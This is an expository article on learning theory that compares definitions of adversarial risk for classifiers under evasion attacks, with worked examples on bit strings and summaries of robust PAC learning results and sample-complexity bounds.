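# Definitions of adversarial risk and how the choice changes what can be learned

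## Learning from examples when inputs can be altered

Adversarial risk is the probability that an attacker can make a trained classifier fail by changing its input slightly. A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an e-mail, and machine-learning algorithms build such functions from labelled examples. Interest in small input changes rose sharply in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that a classifier mislabels only after a carefully chosen perturbation. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) reproduces an example from that work, in which a neural network labels a picture of a school bus an ostrich after a change that a person cannot see. Researchers working on spam filters had met the same problem about a decade before the 2013 work.

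Theorists have since worked out how many examples an algorithm needs to learn a classifier that withstands such an attacker. Their answers range from "about as many as without an attacker" to "no number is enough", even for very simple classifiers. The answers differ partly because theorists count different events as a failure.

### Attacks during training and attacks afterwards

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides attacks on classifiers by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training, for example by inserting or modifying training examples or by tampering with the model's parameters. In an evasion attack, the adversary modifies the inputs to a model that is already trained. For example, a spammer could poison a filter by adding mislabelled messages to its training data, or evade it by rewording a message until it gets through.

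Adversarial risk concerns evasion attacks. The learning algorithm trains on clean, correctly labeled examples, and the attacker can alter only the new inputs given to the trained classifier.

### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard mathematical model of learning from examples goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1984. There is a target c, a function that gives every input its true label, 0 or 1. There is also a probability distribution D over inputs. The learner knows neither. It receives a sample of m inputs, drawn independently from D, each with its label c(x), and it outputs a hypothesis h, which is the classifier. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution:

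error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

No learner can guarantee zero error, because its sample may be unrepresentative, and even a good sample gives little information about inputs that almost never occur. Valiant's model therefore has two tolerances. The accuracy parameter ε is the largest error the hypothesis may have, and the confidence parameter δ is the largest probability with which the learner may exceed that error. A learner that meets both is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of samples must lead to a hypothesis that is wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs.

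A class of functions is PAC learnable if one algorithm achieves this for every target in the class, every distribution and every choice of ε and δ, given enough examples. The number of examples needed is called the sample complexity. Theorists usually want it to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size n of an input, for instance its number of pixels or bits, because an exponential requirement soon exceeds the size of any data set. A class that can be learned from few examples can still take a very long time to compute with.

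This guarantee is distribution-free because it holds for "every distribution". The learner needs no assumption about where the data come from, as long as training and test inputs come from the same source. Many results on altered inputs instead fix the distribution, most often to the uniform one, under which all inputs are equally likely. Learning is easier when the distribution is fixed, so a proof that learning fails under a fixed, natural distribution is a stronger result than a proof that needs a specially built one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, point this out for their own negative results, which all concern the uniform distribution.

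So far the setting has been realizable, meaning that the target belongs to the class the learner is trying to learn. In the agnostic setting there may be no such target, because the labels are noisy or the class is too limited to describe them, and the learner only needs to come within ε of the best function in the class. When there is an attacker, some authors use a stricter form of realizability. They call a problem robustly realizable when some hypothesis in the class outputs the original label on every alteration the attacker may make.

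The number of examples needed to learn a class depends on its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For a class of VC dimension d, the distribution-free sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

Another choice is whether the learner must be proper, meaning that it returns a hypothesis from the class it is learning, or may be improper and return any function. In ordinary PAC learning this choice hardly affects the number of examples needed, but it can greatly affect computation. Gourdeau gives the standard case of formulas that join three conjunctions by "or", for which proper learning is intractable under a widely held assumption and improper learning is easy. When an attacker can alter inputs, the choice can determine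 whether learning is possible. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, recall a 2019 result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, who measured success against the label of the original input. They found a class of VC dimension one, and a set of permitted alterations, for which no proper learner works even in the robustly realizable setting, although improper learners work for every class of finite VC dimension.

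### Bit strings, balls and three simple classes

Much of the theory uses inputs that are strings of n bits. Each bit can stand for a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a certain word occurs in a message. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ, so 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2.

The attacker may flip at most ρ bits of the input x, and ρ is called its budget. All strings within distance ρ of x, including x itself, form the Hamming ball B(x). For n = 5 and ρ = 1, the ball around 10110 holds six strings: 10110, 00110, 11110, 10010, 10100 and 10111. The ball grows quickly with n and ρ, and for n = 100 and ρ = 3 it holds 166,751 strings. For images, the ball usually contains every image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most ρ.

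The usual definitions assume a powerful attacker. Diochnos and colleagues note that, under these definitions, the attacker knows the hypothesis, the target and the distribution completely, and can attack x whenever a suitable string exists in B(x), even if finding that string would take an unrealistic amount of computation.

Three classes of functions on bit strings recur in this literature:

- A monotone conjunction outputs 1 exactly when every bit in a chosen set is 1. The conjunction x₁ ∧ x₃ outputs 1 on 10110, since the first and third bits are both 1, and 0 on 10010. "Monotone" means that no bit appears in negated form.
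- A parity adds up the bits in a chosen set and outputs 1 if the sum is odd. Flipping any single bit in the set changes the output.
- A dictator copies one bit and ignores the rest. It is a monotone conjunction, and also a parity, whose chosen set has a single member.

All three are easy to learn when nobody alters the inputs. For parities, the labelled examples form a system of linear equations modulo 2, which Gaussian elimination solves. An even simpler method works for conjunctions.

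### The elimination algorithm

The learner starts with the conjunction of all n bits. For each example with label 1, it deletes from its hypothesis every bit that is 0 in that example, because any bit the target requires would be 1. It ignores examples with label 0. This procedure, called FIND-S in textbooks, appears without a name in Valiant's 1984 paper.

Take n = 5 and the target c = x₁ ∧ x₃, which the learner does not know. Its hypothesis begins as x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅, and five examples arrive:

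| Example | Label | What the learner does | Hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11101 | 1 | deletes x₄ | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ |
| 01111 | 0 | nothing | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ |
| 11011 | 0 | nothing | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ |
| 10111 | 1 | deletes x₂ | x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ |
| 00110 | 0 | nothing | x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ |

The resulting hypothesis, h = x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅, fits all five examples but is not the target. The fifth bit happened to be 1 in both positive examples, so the learner did not delete x₅. The hypothesis is wrong on strings whose first and third bits are 1 and whose fifth bit is 0. These are four of the 32 strings of length 5, so the error is 1/8 under the uniform distribution.

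Mistakes of this algorithm always lie on the same side. It never deletes a bit that the target requires, so h can output 0 where the truth is 1, but never the reverse. For the same reason h always agrees with the whole sample, and from this agreement a bound on the number of examples follows in a few lines. A particular hypothesis whose error exceeds ε agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^n monotone conjunctions. The probability that any bad one among them survives the sample is therefore at most 2^n · e^(−εm), and this is no larger than δ once

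m ≥ (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The bound is linear in n and holds for every distribution, so monotone conjunctions are PAC learnable, and the elimination algorithm is a proper learner for them. Diochnos and colleagues use n = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 in their experiments, which gives a bound of 7,232 examples.

### What should h(z) be compared with?

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) keeps the PAC model but replaces the ordinary error with an adversarial risk. An algorithm learns a class robustly if, from polynomially many examples and with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a hypothesis whose adversarial risk is at most ε. The definition allows improper learners, and the attacker's budget ρ may grow with n.

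Adversarial risk is hard to define. The attacker changes an input x to some z in B(x), and the classifier outputs h(z). Without an attacker, the output could be compared only with the true label of the one input, but h(z) can be compared with any of three things: h(x), the classifier's answer before the change; c(x), the true label of the original input; or c(z), the true label of the altered input. Gourdeau and colleagues complain that authors have sometimes used the same terms for different notions. Even NIST, within two pages, describes adversarial examples first as inputs that alter the model's predictions and then as inputs that the model misclassifies.

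Each comparison defines a risk as the probability, over x drawn from D, that B(x) contains some z for which the two compared values differ. The last column of the table gives, for each row, an alteration that counts as a successful attack only under that row's comparison. These examples use the target x₁ ∧ x₃ and the learned hypothesis x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ from the run above, with a budget of one bit.

| The attack succeeds if | Name of the risk | Example, x → z |
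|---|---|---|
| h(z) ≠ h(x) | prediction-change risk | 10100 → 10101 |
| h(z) ≠ c(x) | constant-in-the-ball risk | 10100 → 00100 |
| h(z) ≠ c(z) | error-region risk | 00100 → 10100 |

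## Prediction-change risk

For a hypothesis h and a budget ρ, the first risk in the table above is

prediction-change risk of h = Pr[h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z in B(x)], with x drawn from D.

The formula does not include the target c. An input adds to the risk when it lies within distance ρ of an input that h labels differently, so the risk measures how much of the distribution lies near the classifier's decision boundary. For real-valued inputs, *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) calls it boundary volume, and *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) calls it boundary susceptibility probability.

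Diochnos and colleagues find the definition in work by Szegedy and colleagues (2013) and later by Fawzi and colleagues. When a network gives different labels to two pictures that look identical, as with Szegedy's school bus, we can tell that it has failed without knowing which label is right. Fawzi's group studied Gaussian inputs and derived how large a perturbation is enough to change a classifier's prediction.

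A changed prediction is certain to be wrong only if the classifier was right on the original input and the true label is the same throughout the ball. Diochnos and colleagues state both assumptions, which are plausible for an accurate network and an invisible change to a photograph but can fail elsewhere. In the example from the table above, the hypothesis x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ mislabels 10100. Flipping the fifth bit makes its answer correct, but prediction-change risk counts the flip as a successful attack.

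### A measure that needs no labels

Anyone who can run the classifier and draw inputs can study prediction-change risk without labels. In *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) group robustness measures by whether they depend on the classifier alone, on the classifier and the input distribution, or on the true labels as well. Prediction-change risk belongs to the second group. They also postulate that robustness is separate from accuracy, and conclude that a constant classifier is always maximally robust.

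A constant function has zero prediction-change risk because its prediction never changes. A learner that only had to minimise this risk could therefore ignore its examples and output 0 everywhere. On bit strings with ρ ≥ 1 and the uniform distribution, only constant functions have zero risk, because any string can be turned into any other by flipping one bit at a time, and a function that takes both values must change at one of those flips.

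Prediction-change risk is useful as a goal only alongside accuracy. Tibo and colleagues prove a bound for alterations drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 per cent of inputs, and a random alteration changes the true label with probability 1 per cent and the prediction with probability 3 per cent. The classifier is then right on at least 95 − 1 − 3 = 91 per cent of altered inputs. Against a worst-case attacker, the constant-in-the-ball risk is at most the error plus the prediction-change risk.

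Low error and stable predictions can conflict, and Zhang and colleagues quantify the tradeoff when labels are noisy. Take a strip of width w in which the more probable label switches, and let its probability differ from one half by about w^β, where a larger β means a gentler switch. A classifier that gives the whole strip one label adds about w^(β+1) to its error. A classifier that follows the switch exposes about ρ of the inputs to a prediction change, where ρ is the attacker's reach. Up to constants, following the switch lowers the combined risk only if w is larger than ρ^(1/(β+1)). For β = 1 and ρ = 0.01 this width is 0.1, so a good classifier ignores switches in strips up to about ten times as wide as the attacker's reach.

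### Dictators, parities and constants

The table below gives the prediction-change risk of three simple functions under the uniform distribution with a budget of one bit. For comparison, the last column gives the chance that flipping one randomly chosen bit changes the output.

| Function on n bits | Prediction-change risk at ρ = 1 | Chance under one random flip |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
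| Dictator | 1 | 1/n |
| Parity of k bits (k ≥ 1) | 1 | k/n |

A dictator function, which depends on only one of its n input bits, has as high a prediction-change risk as the parity of all n bits, because the attacker knows which bit to flip.

No learner can do much better when the target is a dictator. We can pair each string with the one that differs from it only in the dictator's bit. The target gives the two strings different labels, so h is wrong on one of them whenever it gives both the same label. If h has an error of 1 per cent, this can happen on at most 2 per cent of the pairs. On the other 98 per cent, flipping the dictator's bit changes h's prediction, so its prediction-change risk is at least 0.98. The same argument works for parities.

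Low error does not guarantee low risk for an easy target either. In Hamming's error-correcting code for binary strings of length 127, one string in 128 is a codeword, and every other string is one bit flip away from a codeword. Let the target be the constant 0, and let h output 1 on the codewords and 0 elsewhere. The error of h is only 1/128, but its prediction-change risk is 1 because a single flip can change its output on any string.

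### The boundary mass of the target

The boundary mass of the target c is its prediction-change risk, which is the probability that c is not constant on B(x). A classifier that equals c everywhere never errs, but its prediction-change risk equals this boundary mass.

For the target x₁ ∧ x₃ with a budget of one bit, some flip changes the label unless the first and third bits are both 0, so the target's boundary mass, which is its own prediction-change risk, is 3/4. The hypothesis x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ changes its prediction only on strings with at most one 0 among its three bits, so its prediction-change risk is 1/2. The flawed hypothesis therefore has a lower risk than the target. The gap is larger when the target is 1 exactly on the codewords of Hamming's code. That target has boundary mass 1, while the constant hypothesis 0 has an error below 1 per cent and a prediction-change risk of 0.

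Where c is constant on B(x), the original and altered inputs have the same true label, so it doesn't matter which input's label the classifier is required to match. Differences between the definitions over which label to use can therefore come only from the boundary mass.

### What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate for an input x is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to everything in B(x). Randomized smoothing is a common way to obtain certificates. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) describes it as one of two broad routes to robustness. The smoothed classifier evaluates the original one at many noisy copies of x and returns the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, the answer cannot change when x moves a short distance, and the size of the majority determines that distance.

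Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, note that a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10^200 neighbours, too many to check one by one. A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, and a certificate proves that its prediction is stable, but a failed attack or a missing certificate proves neither. The true share of robust inputs therefore lies between the share with a certificate and the share that survives attack. Mu and Lim report that the gap between these bounds often remains substantial.

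A certificate does not show that the prediction is correct. If the target is a dictator, the constant 0 is certified on every input but wrong on half of them. Certified robust accuracy, the figure in Mu and Lim's comparison, therefore counts an input only if its prediction is also correct, which requires labels. At the boundary of the target, where c takes both values on B(x), a certificate implies that h is wrong somewhere in the ball, because h takes only one value there.

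### Learning halfspaces with small boundary volume

A learning problem that requires both low error and low prediction-change risk rules out constant functions in most cases. Lange and Vasilyan solve this problem for halfspaces, which label an input by which side of a hyperplane it lies on. Their inputs are vectors of n real numbers, and B(x) is the Euclidean ball of radius ρ.

Halfspaces are robust when inputs follow the standard Gaussian distribution, because the probability that an input lies within ρ of a given hyperplane is at most about 0.8ρ. For example, the sign of a single coordinate, the real-valued counterpart of a dictator, has a boundary volume of about 8 per cent at ρ = 0.1. The dictator on bit strings had a risk of 1 because the smallest possible change, flipping one bit, is enough to change its output.

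The difficulty is with the hypothesis the learner returns. In the agnostic setting, where there may be no halfspace that fits the labels exactly, the standard method fits a polynomial to the data and labels each input by whether the polynomial's value exceeds a threshold. The resulting classifier has error close to that of the best halfspace, but its boundary can be very ragged. Lange and Vasilyan give the example of the sign of the product of 1/ε² coordinates. When ε = 0.1, the product has 100 factors, and about 55 per cent of Gaussian inputs lie within 0.01 of the boundary.

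Their algorithm returns a hypothesis with

- error at most opt + O(ε), where opt is the error of the best halfspace;
- boundary volume at most O(ρ + ε).

Here O(·) hides a constant factor. The guarantee covers Gaussian inputs and, more generally, isotropic log-concave distributions with light tails. Isotropic means that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1, and log-concave means that the logarithm of the density is concave. The running time and the number of examples are n^Õ(1/ε²), where Õ also hides logarithmic factors. This matches the best known algorithm without any robustness guarantee, so in theory robustness adds almost nothing to either. Both are still very large, since the exponent is of order 100 for ε = 0.1. Benefiting from a very small ρ requires an even smaller ε, because the boundary bound never falls below order ε.

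The algorithm first fits a polynomial under two extra constraints. One limits noise sensitivity, the chance that random noise changes the answer. The other limits the share of isolated inputs, where noise almost always changes the answer. The constraints use random noise in place of an attacker because this keeps them convex, so a computer can optimise over them. The algorithm then turns the polynomial into a classifier. A single threshold may not keep error, noise sensitivity and isolation all low, so the algorithm cuts the space into four parallel slabs and uses a different threshold in each.

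The last step, a local corrector, turns resistance to noise into resistance to an attacker. The corrector adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10ρ in each coordinate to an input x and estimates how often the classifier g's answer changes from g(x). If it changes more than 80 per cent of the time, the corrector outputs the opposite of g(x). Otherwise it outputs g(x). Such a rule removes isolated points, like Hamming's codewords, where the classifier's answer differs from its answers nearby.

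Suppose only 10 per cent of the noisy copies of x disagree with g(x), and let x′ be any input within ρ of x. The noise is wide enough that moving its centre from x to x′ changes the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points. Allowing one more point for estimation error, at most 16 per cent of the noisy copies of x′ disagree with g(x). If g(x′) equals g(x), the corrector keeps it. If g(x′) differs from g(x), at least 84 per cent of the copies disagree with g(x′), so the corrector flips it. In both cases, x and x′ get the same label.

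When average noise sensitivity is low, the argument for x applies to most inputs. The corrector changes labels only at isolated inputs, so the error it adds is at most the fraction of inputs that are isolated. Halfspaces have no isolated inputs, because at least half of all noise directions lead away from the hyperplane.

Lange and Vasilyan also turn the method into a certificate for customers who do not trust the company that trained their classifier. If randomness gives efficient algorithms no extra power, as many theorists believe, a deterministic test can reject every input where a small perturbation can change the prediction. When the company has followed the algorithm, the test accepts all but an O(ρ + ε) fraction of inputs. The test does not verify the classifier's error rate, so customers must still trust the company about that.

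### Beyond halfspaces

The corrector fails for targets with thin parts. Lange and colleagues consider a band between two parallel hyperplanes only ρ/100 apart. Almost all noisy copies of a point in the band fall outside it, so the corrector gives the band the same label as its surroundings and returns a constant function.

Their 2026 algorithm avoids this for Gaussian inputs. It outputs a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the best function with boundary volume at most Kρ at every radius ρ. The hypothesis itself has boundary volume O(Kρ), with no added ε. K is a constant for balls, of order √(log m) for intersections of m halfspaces, of order m for arbitrary Boolean combinations of m halfspaces, and of order n^(1/4) for convex sets. When Kρ is at most of order ε, the running time is n^Õ(K²/ε²).

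The algorithm learns bounds on how much an attacker could change a polynomial's value, instead of using random noise. Finding the largest and smallest values of a polynomial on a ball is NP-hard, so the algorithm fits a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a. The classifier uses Q(x, 0), while Q(x, ρ) and Q(x, −ρ) bound its values within distance ρ of x from above and below. The bounds are valid if Q always rises at least as fast in a as it can in any direction of x. Q(y, 0) then cannot exceed Q(x, ρ) for any y within distance ρ of x, because moving from (x, ρ) to (y, 0) decreases a, which lowers Q by at least as much as the change in x can raise it. The full algorithm enforces a slightly relaxed version of this condition, which leaves a small set of inputs without valid bounds.

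A proper learner doesn't need a corrector, because a hypothesis from a robust class is robust. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives a proper learner for Boolean functions of halfspaces. For a single halfspace under Gaussian inputs, it runs in time n^O(1/ε²), which matches the 2025 algorithm, and it has a better boundary volume of O(ρ). The corrector still has an advantage for other log-concave distributions, where Lange and Vasilyan knew of no proper learner that runs in less than exponential time in n.

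All these guarantees rest on assumptions about the inputs. Lange and colleagues describe another line of work from 2026, called testable sanitization, which repairs a given classifier under any distribution, but the repaired classifier withstands only alterations smaller by a factor of about √n. Learning from examples without assumptions about the distribution can require exponentially many examples. If the inputs come from an exponentially large set of points that all lie far apart, every labelling of those points is compatible with a boundary volume of zero, so the labels in the sample carry no information about the rest.

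## Constant-in-the-ball risk

A spammer wins if some rewording of a spam message gets past the filter. To count such attacks, we compare the classifier's output on the altered input with the true label of the original:

constant-in-the-ball risk of h = Pr[h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in B(x)], with x drawn from D.

The formula uses only the true label of x, so it also works without a target function. If D is a joint distribution over pairs (x, y), in which the same input can come with different labels, the risk is Pr[h(z) ≠ y for some z in B(x)]. Many authors also replace the ball with an arbitrary set of permitted changes for each input. Gourdeau traces an older name, corrupted-input robustness, to 2015 work by Feige and colleagues.

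### Errors and unstable predictions

An attack on x succeeds under this definition exactly when h errs at x or h is not constant on B(x). The proof has three cases:

- If h errs at x, the attacker can leave the input alone, because x itself belongs to B(x).
- If h is right at x but gives a different label to some z in B(x), then h(z) ≠ h(x) = c(x), so moving x to z succeeds.
- If h is right at x and constant on B(x), then h(z) = c(x) for every z in the ball, and no attack succeeds.

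The event is therefore the union of an ordinary error and a prediction change, which gives

max(error, prediction-change risk) ≤ constant-in-the-ball risk ≤ error + prediction-change risk.

Both *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) and *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) state this identity. An exact sum must not count any input twice, so *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) adds to the error only the inputs that h classifies correctly but that lie near its decision boundary.

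Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the true label is 1 above 0.5, and the attacker can move an input by 0.05. A classifier with its threshold at 0.6 is wrong on inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, and the attacker can change its prediction for inputs between 0.55 and 0.65. Each interval has probability 0.1, but they overlap by 0.05, so the risk is 0.15.

Both bounds can be tight. A constant classifier never changes its prediction, so its risk equals its error, which is the upper bound. The classifier built from Hamming's code in the previous section has an error of 1/128 and a prediction-change risk of 1, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is 1, the lower bound. The upper bound also turns guarantees about stable predictions into guarantees about this risk. For example, Lange and Vasilyan's halfspace learner has constant-in-the-ball risk at most opt + O(ρ + ε).

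When labels are noisy, even the best classifier makes some errors, so Zhang and colleagues measure how far a classifier's risk exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error. They prove that this excess is at most the sum of the classifier's excess ordinary error and its prediction-change risk, and at least half that sum.

### Measuring the risk on a sample

A tester can evaluate this risk using only a labelled sample and the classifier, which is its practical advantage. The empirical risk is the share of examples (x, y) for which h(z) ≠ y for some z in B(x). If the classifier is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that 10,000 fresh examples give an estimate within 1.4 percentage points of the true risk, with 95 per cent confidence. The tester still has to search each ball. Where that is impractical, attacks give a lower bound on the empirical risk and certificates give an upper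 bound.

Unlike the constant-in-the-ball loss, a loss that compares h(z) with c(z) is not a function of h, x and y alone. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* points out that it also depends on the true label of the altered input z, which the sample does not usually contain.

A learner can also train by robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which means choosing the hypothesis in the class with the lowest empirical constant-in-the-ball risk. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) describes adversarial training, the common practice of fitting a network to altered copies of its training examples, as a heuristic version of RERM. Montasser also notes that adversarial training overfits severely, with low risk on the training examples and high risk on new ones.

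### The target's own risk

The target makes no errors, so its constant-in-the-ball risk equals its boundary mass, which can be large. For example, under the uniform distribution with a budget of one bit flip, a parity target has risk 1, while the constant function 0 has risk 1/2 because it mislabels half of all strings.

No function has a lower risk than the constant. Each string x can be paired with the string x′ that differs from it in one fixed bit of the parity's chosen set. The two strings have different true labels, and x lies in the balls around both. Whatever label h gives to x, it differs from c(x) or c(x′), so at least one string in each pair counts towards the risk. A learner that minimises this risk must therefore prefer the constant, which is right half the time, to c itself, which is always right.

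Parities are an extreme case, but Gourdeau proves that when the target is any non-constant monotone conjunction and the adversary can flip one bit, the constant 0 also has lower risk than the target itself. Some researchers respond that a label change near an input is sometimes justified, and have proposed definitions that do not penalise the target for it.

Constant hypotheses become more attractive as the budget ρ grows. When ρ = n, the ball around every string contains all strings, so every non-constant hypothesis has risk 1, and the best hypothesis outputs the more common label everywhere.

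### Robust realizability

A problem is robustly realizable if some hypothesis in the class has zero constant-in-the-ball risk. By the union identity, such a hypothesis makes no errors on the inputs that occur and is constant on the ball around each of them. The balls around two inputs with different labels therefore cannot overlap. On bit strings, such inputs must differ in at least 2ρ + 1 positions.

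When the distribution has full support (every string has positive probability) and ρ ≥ 1, only a constant hypothesis can have zero constant-in-the-ball risk, for the same reason as with prediction-change risk. The hypothesis must also make no errors, so the target must be the same constant function.

The condition is less restrictive when there are gaps between the inputs that occur. Suppose each feature is repeated three times, so that every input consists of blocks 000 and 111, and the target is the first bit. If the attacker can change one bit, the dictator x₁ has risk 1, because the attacker can flip x₁. The majority of the first three bits equals the target on every input that occurs, and no single flip can change it, so its risk is 0. The problem is therefore robustly realizable for a class that contains this majority function, but not for the class of dictators.

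Whether real data have such gaps depends on the task. Gourdeau compares photographs, where boats and dogs are well separated, with handwritten digits, where a small change could turn some digits into an eight.

### A class that no proper learner can learn

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, for any distribution and any sets of permitted alterations. Proper learners can fail because in some classes each hypothesis has weak points that the learner cannot detect from the sample.

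One such class uses 3m inputs whose balls do not overlap. Each hypothesis outputs 0 at one off-centre point in each of m of these balls, and 1 everywhere else. No two hypotheses share a point where they output 0, so the VC dimension is at most one.

Now choose one hypothesis in secret, and let the distribution be uniform over the centres of the 2m balls that are not weak for it. All labels are 1, and the secret hypothesis has risk zero. A proper learner that sees m examples can identify at most m of the balls in use. It must return a hypothesis with m weak balls, and it does best by placing them among the balls it has not seen. On average, at least half of these weak balls are in use, so the average risk is at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4. An improper learner can return the constant 1, which has risk zero but does not belong to the class.

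This construction defeats learners that have m examples. Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions for all values of m into a single class of VC dimension at most one. No number of examples is enough for a proper learner to learn this class.

### Inflating the sample

In the robustly realizable case, their improper learner begins by inflating the sample. For every example (x, y) and every z in B(x), it adds the altered copy (z, y), which keeps the original label. The learner then looks for a classifier that fits the whole inflated sample:

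1. The learner puts weights on the inflated examples. For any weighting, some set of about d of them has the property that every hypothesis in the class that fits the set has a weighted error below 1/3. Here d is the VC dimension.
2. It traces these copies back to their original examples and runs RERM on the originals. The resulting hypothesis fits every altered copy of those examples, including the ones in the chosen set.
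3. It repeats these steps with more weight on the copies that earlier hypotheses got wrong, a method called boosting. Eventually at least 5/9 of the hypotheses are right on each copy, so their majority vote has an empirical constant-in-the-ball risk of zero.
4. It thins out the vote until a small part of the original sample is enough to reconstruct it. The other examples then serve as a test that the vote has passed, which bounds its risk on new inputs.

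With real-valued inputs, the inflated sample can be infinite. In that case, the learner keeps only one copy for each pattern of right and wrong answers that the candidate hypotheses can produce.

Inflation is valid for constant-in-the-ball risk because the correct answer on a perturbed copy is the original point's label. Suppose the target copies the first bit, the sample contains 10110 with label 1, and the adversary can flip one bit. The learner adds 00110 with label 1, which is the required answer even though the target labels that point 0. If success meant matching c(z), the target's label for the perturbed point, the learner would be training on a false label. As Gourdeau observes, it would need knowledge from outside the sample to find the right one.

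Inflation also relies on robust realizability. If the sample contained 00111 with label 0 as well, the copy 00110 would receive both labels, and no classifier could fit the inflated sample. In the agnostic setting, Montasser and colleagues reduce the problem to the realizable case. The learner finds the largest part of the sample on which some hypothesis in the class has zero empirical risk, then works with that part.

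### How many examples are enough

The 2019 bounds depend on the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension after inputs and hypotheses swap roles. It is of order d for halfspaces but can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10. The best known bounds were still exponential in d in early 2025, according to *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025). Two independent papers removed the exponential dependence in August and September 2026. The table gives the order of the number of examples sufficient for an improper learner, whatever alterations are permitted.

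| Source | Robustly realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | (d·d* + log(1/δ))/ε, up to log factors | (d·d* + log(1/δ))/ε², up to log factors |
| Montasser, August 2026 | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε², up to log factors |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026 | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

The September bounds match those for ordinary PAC learning. They are optimal up to constant factors among bounds that hold for all sets of permitted alterations, because an attacker who cannot change anything leaves the ordinary problem. Both follow from one inequality. If R* is the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ a learner with m examples returns a hypothesis with risk at most

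R* + C·(√(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m),

where C is a universal constant.

Both 2026 papers use bagging, which trains many hypotheses on random parts of the sample and combines their votes. A single RERM hypothesis may have a weak point in almost every ball, but voting helps if different hypotheses have different weak points. In the class of 3m balls, no two hypotheses share a weak point, so a majority vote among three different ones outputs 1 everywhere.

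In the realizable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri run RERM on every subset of the sample and take a majority vote. They show that the number q of examples that an attacker could exploit, if the learner had left them out of training, is at most 60d. Their proof counts subsets in two ways:

- For each of the q examples, fix an altered input z on which the vote without that example is wrong. At least half of the subsets that omit the example give a hypothesis that is wrong on z, which is at least a quarter of all subsets.
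- On average, a subset's hypothesis is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of these altered inputs. It follows that at least 1/16 of the 2^m subsets give hypotheses that are wrong on at least q/5 of them.
- For q > d, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers on q points. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m/(16·(eq/d)^d) subsets.
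- RERM is never wrong on an altered copy of an example it has trained on. All subsets with that pattern therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(m − q/5) such subsets.

Comparing the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d, which is impossible for q > 60d. A fresh input is statistically no different from an example left out of training, so the expected risk is at most about 60d/m. For d = 10, this bound guarantees an expected risk of 1 per cent with about 60,000 examples. Combining votes from different initial segments of the sample gives the guarantee with probability 1 − δ. In the agnostic setting, the learner also replaces the majority rule with a threshold chosen using held-out examples.

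Running RERM on all 2^m subsets is impossible in practice, but a random selection of them is enough. Montasser's algorithm needs about d* + log(1/δ) runs, and he proves that the dependence on d* is unavoidable for learners that access the class only through RERM. For every d, he constructs classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any such learner that makes fewer than d* runs has a risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. Each run may also be computationally hard.

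The statement that robust learning needs no extra examples applies to the worst case over distributions. On a particular distribution, robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues for mixtures of two Gaussians in n dimensions, where ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples and robust learning needs at least of order √n/log n.

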